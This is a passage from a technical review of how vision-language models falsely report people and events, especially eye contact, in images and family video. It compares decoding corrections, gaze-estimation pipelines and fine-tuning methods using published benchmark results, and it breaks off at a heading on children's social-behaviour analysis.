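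The events in these examples last from about 20 seconds to five minutes. The results apply best to long recordings, such as an hour of play in which the same people repeat the same games. They are little help in judging whether a model can correctly order two glances three seconds apart.

### People who are not there

Models also attribute actions to people who do not appear in the video. *MASH-VLM* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes existing models reporting a person skiing or snowboarding in a video of an empty, snow-covered mountain.

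The most detailed evidence comes from still images. Madinei, Wen and Eckstein (2026), in *Bridging the Human-VLM Gap in Unwarranted Person Attribution Bias*, collected one-sentence descriptions of 664 images labelled as containing no people. In 102 of them, software had erased the only person. Across 22 open models, 48.8% of descriptions mentioned a person, compared with 12.5% of those written by people.

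A mention of a person is not always a false claim. For example, "a table ready for guests" counts as a mention but doesn't say that anybody is in the room. If only descriptions that say somebody is present are counted, the rates are about 34% for the models and 6.5% for people. Some of the human mentions were correct, because the labels had missed a few visible people and body parts, such as a hand holding a cup.

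The instructions asked for a "best guess of what might be happening", which invites speculation. But people received the same instructions, and Qwen3.5-9B mentioned a person almost as often when the prompt was only "Describe this image" (58%, compared with 65% under the original instructions).

The models mentioned a person in 73% of scenes with tools, 58% of scenes with tableware and 23% of scenes with animals. Human describers mentioned one in about 13% of scenes, whatever the objects were. Typically, the models described "someone" using the objects, such as a person working when the picture showed a laptop on a desk. On another collection of photographs, many of them close-ups of a single object, eight of the models mentioned people only 12% of the time, so the 48.8% is not a general error rate.

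Newer models are no better. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon each mentioned a person in more than half of their descriptions of the 664 images. GPT-5 agreed less with the human descriptions than GPT-4o did, and GPT-6 Astra agreed less than GPT-5.

When the same kind of model judges descriptions, it usually prefers those that don't mention a person who isn't there. Madinei and colleagues used this to build NOBODY, a set of training examples that needed no new human labels. Eight models described photographs with no people in them. Whenever a description mentioned a person, the model wrote another after being told not to mention people, then judged which of the two was better. It compared them twice, in both orders, because models tend to favour one position, and the researchers kept only the pairs where it chose the version without a person both times. They also balanced the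 lengths of the descriptions, since the judges preferred longer ones.

They added pairs from photographs in which people were visible, so that models would not learn to leave people out altogether. The final set has 5,844 pairs, a quarter of them from photographs with people. Training on these pairs makes a model more likely to write the preferred description than the rejected one. The averages for all 22 models, 14 of which had no part in making the pairs, were:

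| Share of descriptions that | Before training | After training | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| mention a person when none is labelled | 48.8% | 10.4% | 12.5% |
| assert that a person is present when none is labelled | 34% | 3.4% | 6.5% |
| mention a person when one is visible | 96.4% | 95.2% | 93.1% |

Telling Qwen3.5-9B not to mention people unless they were visible lowered its rate from 65% to 45%, while training lowered it to 10%. Training the same model on nine existing preference sets, most of them meant to reduce other hallucinations, changed the rate by less than five percentage points. A model that has learned not to invent objects may therefore still invent people, and training against false eye contact would probably need examples of eye contact.

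The training that brought this improvement also made the models less likely to mention people who were hard to notice. In 16 of the images labelled as empty, a person or part of one was visible, and the typical human description mentioned them. The models mentioned them 96% of the time before training and 85% afterwards. These images come from only six scenes, but the same omission could matter in family videos, where a parent is often just a pair of hands at the edge of the frame. Training also slightly increased how often the models mentioned objects that software had erased, from 17% of cases to 20%.

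## Corrections made while the model answers

Researchers can also try to reduce false reports without training, by changing how a model computes each answer. Some methods run the model twice and compare the results, and others change how much weight the model gives to different parts of the video. They all need access to the model's internal values or word probabilities, so most tests use small open models.

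### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding compares the model's output on the real video with its output on a degraded copy that contains less evidence. For each possible next word $y$,

$$\text{score}(y)=(1+a)\log p(y\mid \text{video})-a\log p(y\mid \text{degraded video}),$$

where $a$ sets the strength of the correction. The scores are then converted back into probabilities that add up to 1.

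A model might be asked whether the mother and daughter make eye contact in the clip where the daughter looks at the toy beside her mother's cheek. In this example, "yes" has a probability of 0.6 on the real video and 0.8 on the degraded copy. With $a=1$, "yes" gets a weight of 0.6² ÷ 0.8 = 0.45 and "no" gets 0.4² ÷ 0.2 = 0.80, so the corrected probability of "yes" is 0.45 ÷ 1.25 = 0.36 and the answer changes to "no". An answer that stays likely when the evidence is lost probably came from the prior. Here "yes" was more likely without the evidence, so something in the real video must have lowered its probability.

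The same arithmetic can also do harm, as these invented cases show:

| What the clip shows | "Yes", real video | "Yes", degraded copy | "Yes", corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No eye contact, but the prior favours it | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Clear eye contact | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Eye contact that is hard to see | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| No eye contact, and the degraded copy favours "no" | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.64 |

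In the third row the correction turns a true report into a missed event, and in the fourth it creates a false event.

Most versions also rule out any word that is much less likely than the top word on the real video, usually less than a tenth as likely. This keeps the subtraction from promoting nonsense, but it also stops the correction from overturning the most confident false reports. With a cutoff of one tenth, these are the "yes" answers with a probability above about 0.91.

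For a yes-or-no question, the formula can be rewritten with log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by that of "no". If $L$ is the log-odds on the real video and $L_d$ on the degraded copy, the corrected value is

$$L+a(L-L_d).$$

Suppose the degraded copy is so poor that the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 for every clip. With $a=1$, the corrected answer is then "yes" whenever the original probability was above two thirds. This is the same as raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.67. It produces fewer false reports but more missed events, and the model gets no better at telling clips apart. The correction can do better only if the answers on the degraded copies vary from clip to clip in a way that helps separate false reports from true ones.

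Qwen3-VL-8B may be close to this case, since it usually answers yes to questions about mutual gaze even without an image, and a higher cut-off would not help much.

### Adding noise

The method began with still images. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023), Leng, Zhang and colleagues made the degraded copies by adding random noise to photographs. They asked three models whether particular objects were present, and "yes" was the correct answer half the time. This method, usually called VCD, raised accuracy in every setting they tested.

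The gains did not always come from fewer false reports. On one set of questions about plausible but absent objects, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 79% to 81% and its recall from 73% to 83%, but the published precision implies that its false positive rate also rose, from 15% to 22%. InstructBLIP improved as intended, as its false positive rate fell from 27% to 20% with almost no change in recall.

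Even that improvement may not come from the contrast. The unmodified models in these tests chose each word at random according to its probability, so a model that was 91% sure of "no" would still say "yes" 9% of the time. The rule that removes unlikely words prevents most of these errors by itself. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) found that this rule accounted for nearly all of the gain over random sampling.

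They then compared VCD with a version of LLaVA-1.5 that always chose the most probable word. The recall and false positive rates below follow from the accuracy and the share of yes answers that they report:

| | Accuracy | Recall (calculated) | False positive rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier questions, unmodified | 87.1% | 76% | 2% |
| Easier questions, VCD | 88.6% | 85% | 8% |
| Harder questions, unmodified | 80.9% | 85% | 23% |
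| Harder questions, VCD | 78.0% | 91% | 35% |

VCD made the model answer "yes" more often on both sets. The noise had made "no" more likely, so subtracting the noisy result pushed the model towards "yes", as in the fourth row of the invented cases. This improved results where the model had answered "yes" too rarely and worsened them elsewhere. Yin and colleagues got similar gains by simply telling the model to answer "yes" if possible.

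Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested more directly whether VCD distinguishes false answers from true ones. They ranked LLaVA-1.5's "yes" answers by how strongly VCD pushed each one towards "no". A false "yes" ranked above a true one 52% of the time, hardly better than the 50% expected by chance. A simple classifier could detect from the model's internal activity whether the object asked about was present, so VCD left useful information unused. In image descriptions, replacing VCD's correction with random numbers of similar size worked at least as well.

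Leng and colleagues did not test VCD on video, but later researchers did. *Relaxing Anchor-Frame Dominance for Mitigating Hallucinations in Video Large Language Models* reports tests in which every model always chose the most probable word. VCD raised the paired score on VideoHallucer from 17% to 26% for Video-LLaVA and from 27% to 35% for LLaVA-NeXT-Video. On the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, it lowered accuracy by about two points on questions about things not in the video. VCD also took almost six times as long per answer as the unmodified model.

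### Removing frames or reversing the video

A model may falsely report an action because it recognises the objects without following the movement. Temporal contrastive decoding (TCD) addresses this by removing frames instead of adding noise, which damages the appearance of a scene. Zhang and colleagues introduced TCD with EventHallusion, and compared 32 frames with 8 for LLaVA-NeXT-Video, 16 with 4 for VideoChat2, and 12 with 8 for VILA.

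Accuracy on the yes-or-no questions rose by two to three points for all three models, or 8 to 13 more correct answers out of 409. VILA did slightly worse on videos that showed only a rare event. Accuracy also depended on the degraded copy. When that copy had a single frame, LLaVA-NeXT-Video scored 64.3%, slightly below the 64.8% it got with no correction. TCD roughly doubles the time per answer because the model processes two versions of the video.

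MotionCD uses the same video played backwards. Kong and colleagues reasoned that reversing a clip keeps the objects but changes the action, so that opening a book becomes closing it. They average the model's scores for the two directions and use that as the degraded result, which is equivalent to contrasting the original with the reversed clip at half the stated strength. They set the strength to 20, so $a$ is effectively 10, and very small differences between the two directions can change the answer. For example, if "yes" has a probability of 0.60 forwards and 0.62 backwards, the corrected probability is 0.39.

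The correction raised VideoChat2-Mistral's paired accuracy on MHBench from 19% to 36%. Kong and colleagues had chosen the settings on that same model, and the results were weaker on other models. Video-LLaVA rose from 7.5% to 10.4%, and VideoChat2 fell from 31.5% to 29.2%. They also tried other degraded copies of the video on VideoChat2-Mistral. Accuracy was 30% with visual noise and 24% with shuffled frames, but leaving out the video gave 17% and repeating one frame gave 10%, both below the 19% without correction.

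MotionCD lowered scores on broader tests when Cai and colleagues applied it to four models. The paired score on VideoHallucer fell by four to ten points for all four, and scores on MVBench, a general test of video understanding, fell by two to six points. MotionCD was designed for actions that have an opposite, and it can evidently make answers to other kinds of questions worse. A model also takes about three times as long with MotionCD as without it.

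### Reweighting the picture

Other methods change how strongly parts of the video influence the answer. DINO-HEAL, which Li and colleagues introduced with VidHalluc, uses a second vision model, DINOv2, to estimate which parts of each frame stand out. It resizes DINOv2's map of patch weights to fit the video-language model's grid, converts the weights to values between 0 and 1, and multiplies the visual features by them.

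DINO-HEAL raised scores by an average of three percentage points across five models and several tasks, but the gains varied widely. On yes-or-no questions about actions, Video-LLaVA rose from 27% to 34%, while VideoLLaMA2, the newest of the weak performers, stayed at 50%. VideoLLaMA2 gained 18 points in judging the order of events, which is surprising because the method works on each frame separately. In tests by Cai and colleagues, DINO-HEAL changed VideoHallucer scores by less than a point for every model. It adds fairly little time per answer, between 6% and 44%.

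DINO-HEAL has a weakness on questions about gaze. DINOv2 never receives the question, so it produces the same map whether the user asks about eye contact or the colour of the sofa. The map emphasises foreground objects, which in the toy clip include both the toy and the mother's face. Emphasising both does not help the model identify which one the daughter is looking at.

### Reducing the dominance of one frame

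A language model uses attention weights to control how much each earlier token contributes to the next word. The April 2026 study of anchor frames found that these weights often concentrate on one position in the video, regardless of what the frame there shows. Video-LLaVA gives the most weight to the first of eight frames, and LLaVA-NeXT-Video to the seventh. When the researchers replaced that frame with a black one, the models still gave its position the most weight.

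Hiding the favoured frame from most layers of LLaVA-NeXT-Video raised its paired score on VideoHallucer from 27.1% to 29.3%, while hiding a random frame lowered it slightly. The researchers then developed a gentler correction, decoder-side temporal rebalancing (DTR). In the middle and later layers, DTR measures how far each frame's attention score falls below that of the favoured frame. It then raises every frame's score, with the largest increases for the frames furthest below. The model needs only one pass, so an answer takes only 6% longer.

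DTR improved the overall hallucination scores of all seven models tested, including Qwen3-VL-8B and two versions of InternVL3.5. It also raised MVBench scores by 0.1 to 1.5 points.

DTR seems to have helped Video-LLaVA mostly by giving more weight to the video as a whole, relative to the text, and only partly by balancing the frames. On two groups of VideoHallucer questions, average accuracy was 21% without correction and 43% with DTR. Raising the weight of all frames equally gave 38%, about three quarters of DTR's gain. Raising the weight of only the neglected frames balanced the frames more evenly than raising them all, but gave only 29%.

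More attention to the video does not always improve accuracy. Cai and colleagues altered the visual codes of two models to make the models attend to them more, and accuracy fell in three of four tests. They suggest that the extra attention may have gone to parts of the video unrelated to the question.

### Attention-guided perturbation

Cai and colleagues use attention differently in their own method, published in October 2026. It is a form of contrastive decoding that makes a new degraded copy for each question:

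1. The model reads the video and the question, and the program measures how much attention goes to the visual tokens just before the first word of the answer.
2. The program calculates which small changes to the visual codes would reduce that attention.
3. It makes those changes in several steps, within a fixed limit on their total size.
4. It uses the altered codes as the degraded copy and applies the contrastive formula to every word of the answer.

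With the correction method, the paired VideoHallucer score rose by 1.3 to 4.0 points on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Video-LLaVA, but fell by 0.7 points on LLaVA-NeXT-Video. Answers took about four to six times as long.

The changes below are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in percentage points relative to the unmodified model. The times come from two of the other models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Video-LLaVA.

| Method | VideoHallucer, pairs | EventHallusion | Video-MME | MVBench | Time per answer |
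|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-HEAL | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.1 | 1.1–1.4 times |
| TCD | −0.3 | +2.1 | +0.4 | +0.2 | 2.0–2.3 times |
| MotionCD | −7.6 | +3.5 | −7.0 | −6.1 | 2.9–3.1 times |
| Attention-guided perturbation | +1.3 | +3.1 | +1.1 | +0.3 | 3.8–6.3 times |

Video-MME, like MVBench, tests general video understanding. The new method is the most consistent of the four, but its gains on this model are small and the study gives no margins of error. *VADER* (2026) also adapts to each video and question, by choosing which layers to change and how strongly. Its degraded copy removes visual evidence frame by frame, so that neighbouring frames cannot supply what is missing.

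### Better judgement or more noes

A model that says "no" more often will report fewer false events even if its judgement is no better. This can also raise its score on EventHallusion, because "no" is always the right answer in two of the three groups of videos. ShareGPT4Video, which said "yes" to almost everything, got 68% right in the third group, so "yes" must be the right answer to roughly 70% of the questions there. By that estimate, a program that always said "no" would score about 67% on the whole test. TCD's best overall scores on its three original models were 67.5%, 66.5% and 34.7%.

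The separate groups are more informative. If a correction only makes a model more negative, accuracy should rise in the two groups where "no" is always right and fall in the mixed group. These are the results for DTR, before and after correction:

| | Rare event throughout (always "no") | Misleading question (always "no") | Common and rare events mixed (mostly "yes") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 29% → 53% | 41% → 77% | 58% → 47% |
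| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 45% → 52% | 50% → 67% | 68% → 64% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64% → 66% | 88% → 90% | 60% → 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62% → 63% | 96% → 96% | 65% → 73% |

The results for the two older models fit the expected shift towards "no", and the fall in the mixed group probably means that they missed more events. Video-LLaVA could shift a long way in that direction, because *Enhancing Video Representations with Spatiotemporal-Semantic Residual to Mitigate Hallucinations* (2026) found that, without correction, it answered "yes" on VideoHallucer 36 percentage points more often than it should have.

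The Qwen models improved mainly in the mixed group and lost nothing in the others, so answering "no" more often can't explain their gains. On VideoHallucer, however, the DTR study reports only how well the Qwen models rejected things that were not in the video, so it is unclear whether they also began to reject things that were in it.

The attention-guided method has better evidence that it improves discrimination. It raised scores on Video-MME and MVBench, which are multiple-choice tests on which a preference for "no" would not help. When Cai and colleagues changed the visual codes by the same amount in random directions, most of the benefit disappeared. This control is useful because random numbers worked as well as VCD in the image study.

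They also measured how far the correction moved the first word of the answer towards the right option. On VideoHallucer, half of the right answers are "yes", so a uniform push towards "no" would average about zero. The average was positive but tiny for both models tested. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B it was 0.0175 on the log-odds scale with $a=1$, enough to move a probability from 50% to 50.4%. The typical correction was slight, though some answers must have moved much further. The study does not report recall and false positive rates separately.

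Correcting answers towards "no" would harm some models. *Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025) found that Qwen and Claude models already answered yes 17 to 20 percentage points less often than they should have, while small models tended to answer yes by default. The direction of the bias also depends on the question. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, answers yes too often when asked about mutual gaze. A correction strength chosen on one kind of question may therefore be wrong for another.

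### Applying the corrections to eye contact

None of these studies reports separate results for gaze or social events. Their gains may not carry over to these cases, and the way the methods work gives specific reasons to doubt that they would.

In the toy clip, the daughter looks at the toy throughout. The remaining frames still show this after others are removed, so the model will probably give the same answer to both versions. The term $L-L_d$ is then zero, and TCD changes nothing. Reversing the video does not help either, because it does not change whether two people meet each other's eyes. MotionCD would be better suited to questions about order, such as who looked up first.

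TCD could make false reports more likely in some clips. If the model mistakes a brief turn of the head for eye contact, and the degraded copy leaves out the frame showing the turn, "yes" will be more likely on the full video than on the copy. TCD will then make the false "yes" even more likely.

A more suitable degraded copy might blur only the eyes and leave the heads, the toy and the background unchanged. Leng and colleagues suggested blurring single objects as an improvement on noise. If a model's "yes" depended on the eyes, the blur should weaken it. If the "yes" came from the direction of the heads, the answer should stay the same, but then $L-L_d$ is again zero and the formula leaves the false report in place. In the controlled photographs, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-30B effectively ignored the eyes, and contrasting the outputs can't amplify evidence that a model doesn't use. Cai and colleagues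 warn that errors from missed or poorly encoded visual evidence may also persist after their correction.

Rebalancing the frames seems more promising for missed glances. A short glance may appear in only one sampled frame, and a model that gives more weight to another frame could miss it. The benefit for false events is less clear, because giving two frames equal weight does not stop the model from merging looks that happened at different times.

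Changing the prompt is simpler than any of these methods, but asking Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step lowered its score on mutual gaze.

A fair test of these corrections on mutual gaze would compare the corrected model with the unmodified one at a stricter cut-off, set so that both give the same number of yes answers. Suppose a correction cuts Qwen3-VL-8B's false positive rate from 41% to 30%, but also cuts its recall from 93% to 80%. If the stricter cut-off alone would give the same two figures, the correction is no better than changing the cut-off. The EyeVLM benchmark could be used to test corrections that rely on noise or blurred eyes, but not TCD, MotionCD or DTR, because it consists of single frames.

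## Gaze information and further training

If a model never works out where people are looking, changing how it chooses its words can't supply that information. Developers can run a specialist gaze model first and pass its results to the language model, or they can train the vision-language model further so that it makes better use of the picture.

### How a specialist gaze model works

A specialist gaze model takes a picture and the position of one person's head, and predicts the point the person is looking at. Many of these models have two branches. One estimates the direction of gaze from a crop of the head, and the other processes the whole scene to find things that people tend to look at. The model then combines the two results, so a toy in front of the face scores higher than the same toy behind the head. Gaze-LLE, a simpler model, passes the whole picture through a general vision network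 once, marks the position of the head, and uses a small decoder to find the target.

The output is a heatmap, a grid that scores how likely each small area of the picture is to contain the target. The predicted point is where the score is highest. Roughly, two people count as looking at each other if each person's predicted point falls on the other's head.

*GazeCoT* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained an improved version called GazeLLE-v3. On a standard set of photographs, its predictions were on average 9.3% of the picture's size away from the points annotators marked, compared with 9.6% for a human. But it was still much worse than people at identifying which object someone was looking at. Ye and colleagues explain that average distance ignores the direction of an error, and a small error in the wrong direction can land on a different object. If a face takes up a tenth of the frame's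 width, an average error is about as wide as the face, so the model can mistake a look at the toy for a look at the mother.

### Eye contact from a worn camera

A neural network has matched human experts on an easier version of the problem. In *Detection of eye contact with deep neural networks*, Chong, Clark-Whitney and colleagues (2020) filmed young children playing at a table with an examiner who wore glasses with a small camera in the bridge. A child who looks at the examiner's eyes is also looking almost straight into the camera, so the network needs only a crop of the child's face and doesn't have to find a target somewhere in the room.

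The network first learned head and gaze direction from public datasets, then trained on 4.3 million frames of 103 children, with each frame labelled for eye contact. On 18 other children, its precision was 93.6% and its recall 94.3%. Ten trained coders, each compared with the consensus of the others, averaged 91.8% precision and 94.6% recall. Eye contact occurred in 7% of the test frames, so the network's precision and recall imply a false positive rate of about 0.5%.

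The detector's accuracy does not carry over to a camera across the room. Chong and colleagues note that a model would then have to estimate head and gaze direction in three dimensions. They also removed a toy hat, comb and glasses from one of the two play sessions, because nobody could be sure whether a child was looking at the examiner's eyes or at a toy held near them. The clip with the toy beside the mother's cheek has the same ambiguity. Because the camera never shows the examiner's eyes, the detector measures only one-way looking.

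### Turning gaze into marks and text

GazeCoT, the system that Ye and colleagues built around GazeLLE-v3, gives gaze estimates to an ordinary vision-language model without retraining it:

1. A face detector finds each face in the picture.
2. GazeLLE-v3 produces a heatmap for each person.
3. The program makes a copy of the picture for each person and draws a box around the head, a dot at the predicted target and a line between them.
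4. It cuts out the area around the target, and a small vision-language model describes that area in one short sentence. The program keeps the sentence and discards the cut-out.
5. The main model receives the original picture, the marked copies and the sentences, all labelled, and reasons about them before answering.

In the toy clip, the daughter's gaze line should end at the toy, and the sentence should describe a toy next to a woman's cheek. The main model then has to interpret a line instead of eyes a few pixels wide.

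Ye and colleagues tested GazeCoT on photographs used in Zhang and colleagues' study, which show people looking at objects on a table. GPT-4.1 got 44% right on its own, hardly better than guessing, and 68% with GazeCoT, well below people's 89%. On 320 harder questions about social situations, GazeCoT raised the scores of four language models by about ten percentage points on average. One of these pictures shows an adult and a child decorating cakes, with the adult looking at her own work. A model reported that the adult was supervising the child, but when given gaze information it correctly answered that they were doing different things.

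The test with footage closest to family video used 11 clips of 20 to 60 seconds, showing parents playing with children aged three to six. GPT-4.1 wrote notes on each clip from one frame per second and a transcript, once with gaze marks and once without. Ten graduate students in early childhood education rated the notes on a seven-point scale without knowing which system produced them. The average accuracy rating was 5.4 with gaze marks and 4.0 without, and the ratings for usefulness and trustworthiness were also about a point higher with them.

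In interviews afterwards, one rater said the notes with gaze marks contained much less made-up content. Another said the notes without them sometimes described shifts in shared attention that never happened. This is some of the most direct evidence that gaze information reduces false reports of events, but it comes from raters' opinions, and nobody counted the false reports. The ratings also do not show how well the system detects eye contact. In a published example, the notes describe parent and child as focused on the toys and on each other, but the only gaze evidence in them is that both were looking at the play area.

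### When the gaze estimate is wrong

Ye and colleagues did not directly test the effect of wrong gaze estimates, for instance by moving the dot from the toy to the face. Their other results suggest that the language model mostly repeats the gaze model's errors. When they replaced GazeLLE-v3 with the older Gaze-LLE, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the photographs fell from 68% to 54%. With GazeLLE-v3, all four language models scored close to 70%, although GPT-5 is much more capable than GPT-4.1 Mini. One would expect such similar scores if the gaze model was limiting accuracy.

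The instructions to the main model also describe the dot as the place where the person is looking, without indicating how reliable it is. Every heatmap has a highest point, so the program can draw a line to an object in the picture even when the person is looking out of the frame. In one published failure, GazeLLE-v3 did not account for a cup blocking a drinker's view. If the dots for mother and daughter both land on a face by mistake, the language model receives apparent proof of eye contact. Passing on the heatmap's uncertainty, or drawing several possible targets, might reduce this risk.

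### Training on questions about gaze

Wang and colleagues instead trained Qwen3-VL-8B to answer questions about gaze. Each training example has a picture, one question and one answer. Questions about mutual gaze identify the two people by head coordinates, as in the test, and the answer is 1 or 0. Each type of question has ten wordings so that the model does not depend on one phrasing.

Wang and colleagues trained the model in two stages. They first used photographs from the GazeFollow collection to train it to give the coordinates of the point a person was looking at. They then trained it on yes-or-no questions from the same video collection as the test, but not from the test clips. They left the vision encoder unchanged and trained only small sets of weights added to the language model. They also tried joint training, which mixed all the tasks and datasets. The table gives F1 scores on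 single frames from the two video collections.

| | Before training | Trained for one dataset | Joint training | MTGS (specialist) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual gaze, VideoAttentionTarget | 0.794 | 0.929 | 0.894 | 0.895 |
| Mutual gaze, ChildPlay | 0.769 | 0.887 | 0.905 | 0.862 |
| One-way looking, VideoAttentionTarget | 0.699 | 0.829 | 0.808 | 0.832 |
| One-way looking, ChildPlay | 0.648 | 0.789 | 0.797 | 0.744 |

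The trained model did better than the specialist on mutual gaze in both collections. Joint training helped on ChildPlay but hurt on VideoAttentionTarget. Each version was trained only once, and the ChildPlay test has only 213 different cases of mutual gaze, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The improvement on VideoAttentionTarget shows that false reports fell. The false positive rate was about 41% before training, and the F1 of 0.929 afterwards is possible on a balanced test only if the rate fell to 15% or lower. Recall was about 93% before training and could be anywhere from 87% to 100% afterwards. If it stayed at 93%, the false positive rate would be about 7%. At a prevalence of 5%, about 40% of the model's reports of mutual gaze would then be true, compared with about 11% before.

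It is less clear what the model learned. The vision encoder did not change, so its output must already have contained useful information that the language model was not using. That information could be about the eyes or the direction of the head. Testing the trained model on photographs in which the head and eyes point in different directions would help to show which. The model may also have learned which arrangements of heads usually go with mutual gaze in these videos. Before training, it could barely distinguish the cases when given only the head coordinates, but Wang and colleagues did not repeat that test after training.

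### Why negative examples matter

In the original labels, most pairs of people are not looking at each other. A model trained on them could get most answers right by always answering no, and one trained only on positive examples could always answer yes. Wang and colleagues therefore used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so that always giving the same answer would be right only half the time.

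A model trained on balanced data, where half the examples show mutual gaze, will overestimate the probability of mutual gaze in video where it is rarer. Suppose the model gives a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and this is accurate for balanced data. If the real prevalence is 5%, those odds must be divided by 19, which gives a probability of about 17%. To report mutual gaze only when it is more likely than not, the model would need a cut-off of 95% instead of 50%.

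To correct for the imbalance, Chong and colleagues instead kept all the frames but gave those without eye contact a tenth of the normal weight in training. They then chose a cut-off of 0.9 using recordings set aside from the training data. A user with a few hundred labelled frames of ordinary footage could adjust the cut-off of a model like Qwen3-VL-8B in the same way.

The choice of negative examples matters in both training and testing. Near misses would force a model to use finer evidence than head direction. The training examples went through the same filtering as the test cases, so they probably contain fewer difficult cases than family video does.

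### Altered videos

Like *No Place to Hide* (Huang and colleagues), *CounterVid* (Poppi, Uzkent and colleagues, 2026) generates videos that differ mainly in the action, but it uses them as negative examples in training. The method starts with one frame from a real video, and a language model proposes several actions that could follow. For each action, an image editor creates a final frame, and a video generator fills in the roughly three seconds between the two frames. The clips show the same people and room but different actions. Clips joined in different orders serve as examples for training on timing.

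The 26,167 training pairs are of two kinds. In a text pair, the video stays the same and the model learns to prefer the right answer to a wrong one. In a video pair, the answer $A$ to a question $Q$ stays the same, and the model learns to find it more likely with the matching video $V^+$ than with the altered one $V^-$. The loss for a video pair, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

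$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(A\mid V^+,Q)-r(A\mid V^-,Q)\,]\big).$$

Here $r$ is the change in the answer's log-probability since training began, $\beta$ is a fixed scaling factor, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. If the model ignores the video, the two values of $r$ are equal and the bracket is zero. The loss falls only if training makes the answer depend on what the video shows.

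These are the accuracies in percent for two open models:

| | Before training | Text pairs only | Text and video pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, CounterVid's own test | 57.8 | 63.9 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, EventHallusion | 70.1 | 72.7 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, order of events in VidHalluc | 82.7 | 87.8 | 90.5 |
| InternVL3-9B, CounterVid's own test | 53.8 | 72.0 | 74.0 |
| InternVL3-9B, EventHallusion | 64.6 | 73.5 | 73.7 |
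| InternVL3-9B, order of events in VidHalluc | 39.3 | 83.5 | 88.8 |

Training on ordinary captions changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on CounterVid's test by less than a point, so the gains don't come from extra training alone. But most of the gains appear when the model trains only on text pairs. Video pairs help mainly with the order of events, where the model has to follow the footage to answer correctly. Some of the gain on EventHallusion could also come from a stronger tendency to answer "no".

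Applying the method to eye contact would require generating pairs of clips that differ only in where a child looks. CounterVid's clips are 680 pixels wide, so if a face filled a tenth of the frame's width, each eye would be about 14 pixels wide. The generator would have to draw the eyes accurately at that size. Even for the larger actions in CounterVid, human reviewers judged 5% of the labels they checked to be wrong and 7% ambiguous. Poppi and colleagues also say that their method does not directly address interactions between several people. Pairs of real frames taken a second apart, one with eye contact and one without, may be better training data.

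### Training attention with human gaze

Pani and Yang (2025), in *Gaze-VLM*, used recordings from people who wore a camera and an eye tracker. During training, they compared the model's attention to each patch of a frame with a map of where the wearer had looked, and penalised the difference:

$$\text{penalty}=\sum_i A_i\log\frac{A_i}{H_i},$$

where $A_i$ is the share of the model's attention on patch $i$ and $H_i$ is the wearer's share. The penalty is largest when the model attends to places the wearer ignored. After training, the model works from ordinary video without an eye tracker.

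Evaluators checked 200 descriptions from each model without knowing which model had written them. They found clearly invented or unrelated content in 41 descriptions from the ordinary model and 28 from the trained one. If the two sets are treated as independent, the true reduction could be anywhere from about −1 to 14 percentage points, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

The wearer usually looks at the object they are using, so their gaze helps a model name the right object. To judge eye contact between two other people, however, the model has to attend to both faces, and the wearer may have been looking at neither. A version for eye contact could reward attention to the two people's eyes, but the model could still misread where those eyes are looking.

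### Data, new footage and missed events

The remedies differ in what they require and in how far researchers have tested them beyond the original data:

| | Data for training | Tests on other footage | Missed events |
|---|---|---|---|
| GazeCoT | None for the language model; about 130,000 people with marked gaze targets for the gaze model | Photographs and parent–child clips | Not counted |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B | The same gaze targets, plus yes-or-no labels | Only for locating gaze targets | Recall 87–100% on VideoAttentionTarget (calculated) |
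| CounterVid | 26,167 generated pairs | Gains on most outside tests | Combined with other errors |
| Gaze-VLM | About 33 hours of first-person video with eye tracking | Smaller gains on a second first-person collection | Not counted |

GazeCoT is the easiest to try on new footage because its users can replace either model without further training. However, GPT-4.1 took 11 seconds per question with the full system, compared with 5 seconds without it. Leaving out the text descriptions saved most of the extra time without lowering accuracy on the simple photographs, but it lowered accuracy on the more complex scenes.

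Fine-tuning needs much more data. With 1,000 examples from GazeFollow, Qwen3-VL-8B's average error in gaze direction was 25°. It fell to 20° with 10,000 examples, 16° with 50,000 and 14.5° with the full set. The model's learning about target location transferred to both video collections, where training only on GazeFollow cut its average distance from the true target by about half. Wang and colleagues did not run an equivalent test for mutual gaze, such as training on VideoAttentionTarget and testing on ChildPlay, so the high F1 scores may not hold for family recordings from another source.

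Each remedy could also cause a model to miss real events. GazeCoT's face detector works poorly on people turned away from the camera, and GazeCoT cannot estimate gaze without a detected face. One of the ten raters trusted GazeCoT's notes less because they left out details unrelated to gaze. Gaze-VLM's penalty discourages attention to anything the wearer did not look at, which could include a child waving at the edge of the frame. When Pani and Yang made the penalty ten times stronger, the descriptions became slightly less accurate, though they did not measure whether omissions were the reason.

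## Errors in the analysis of children's social behaviour

Researchers and therapists look for small social signals, such as eye contact, in recordings of young children, and coding these signals by hand is slow. A video-language model could do part of the work, but if it reports an event that did not happen, the error can change what parents hear about their child.

### Observation and judgement

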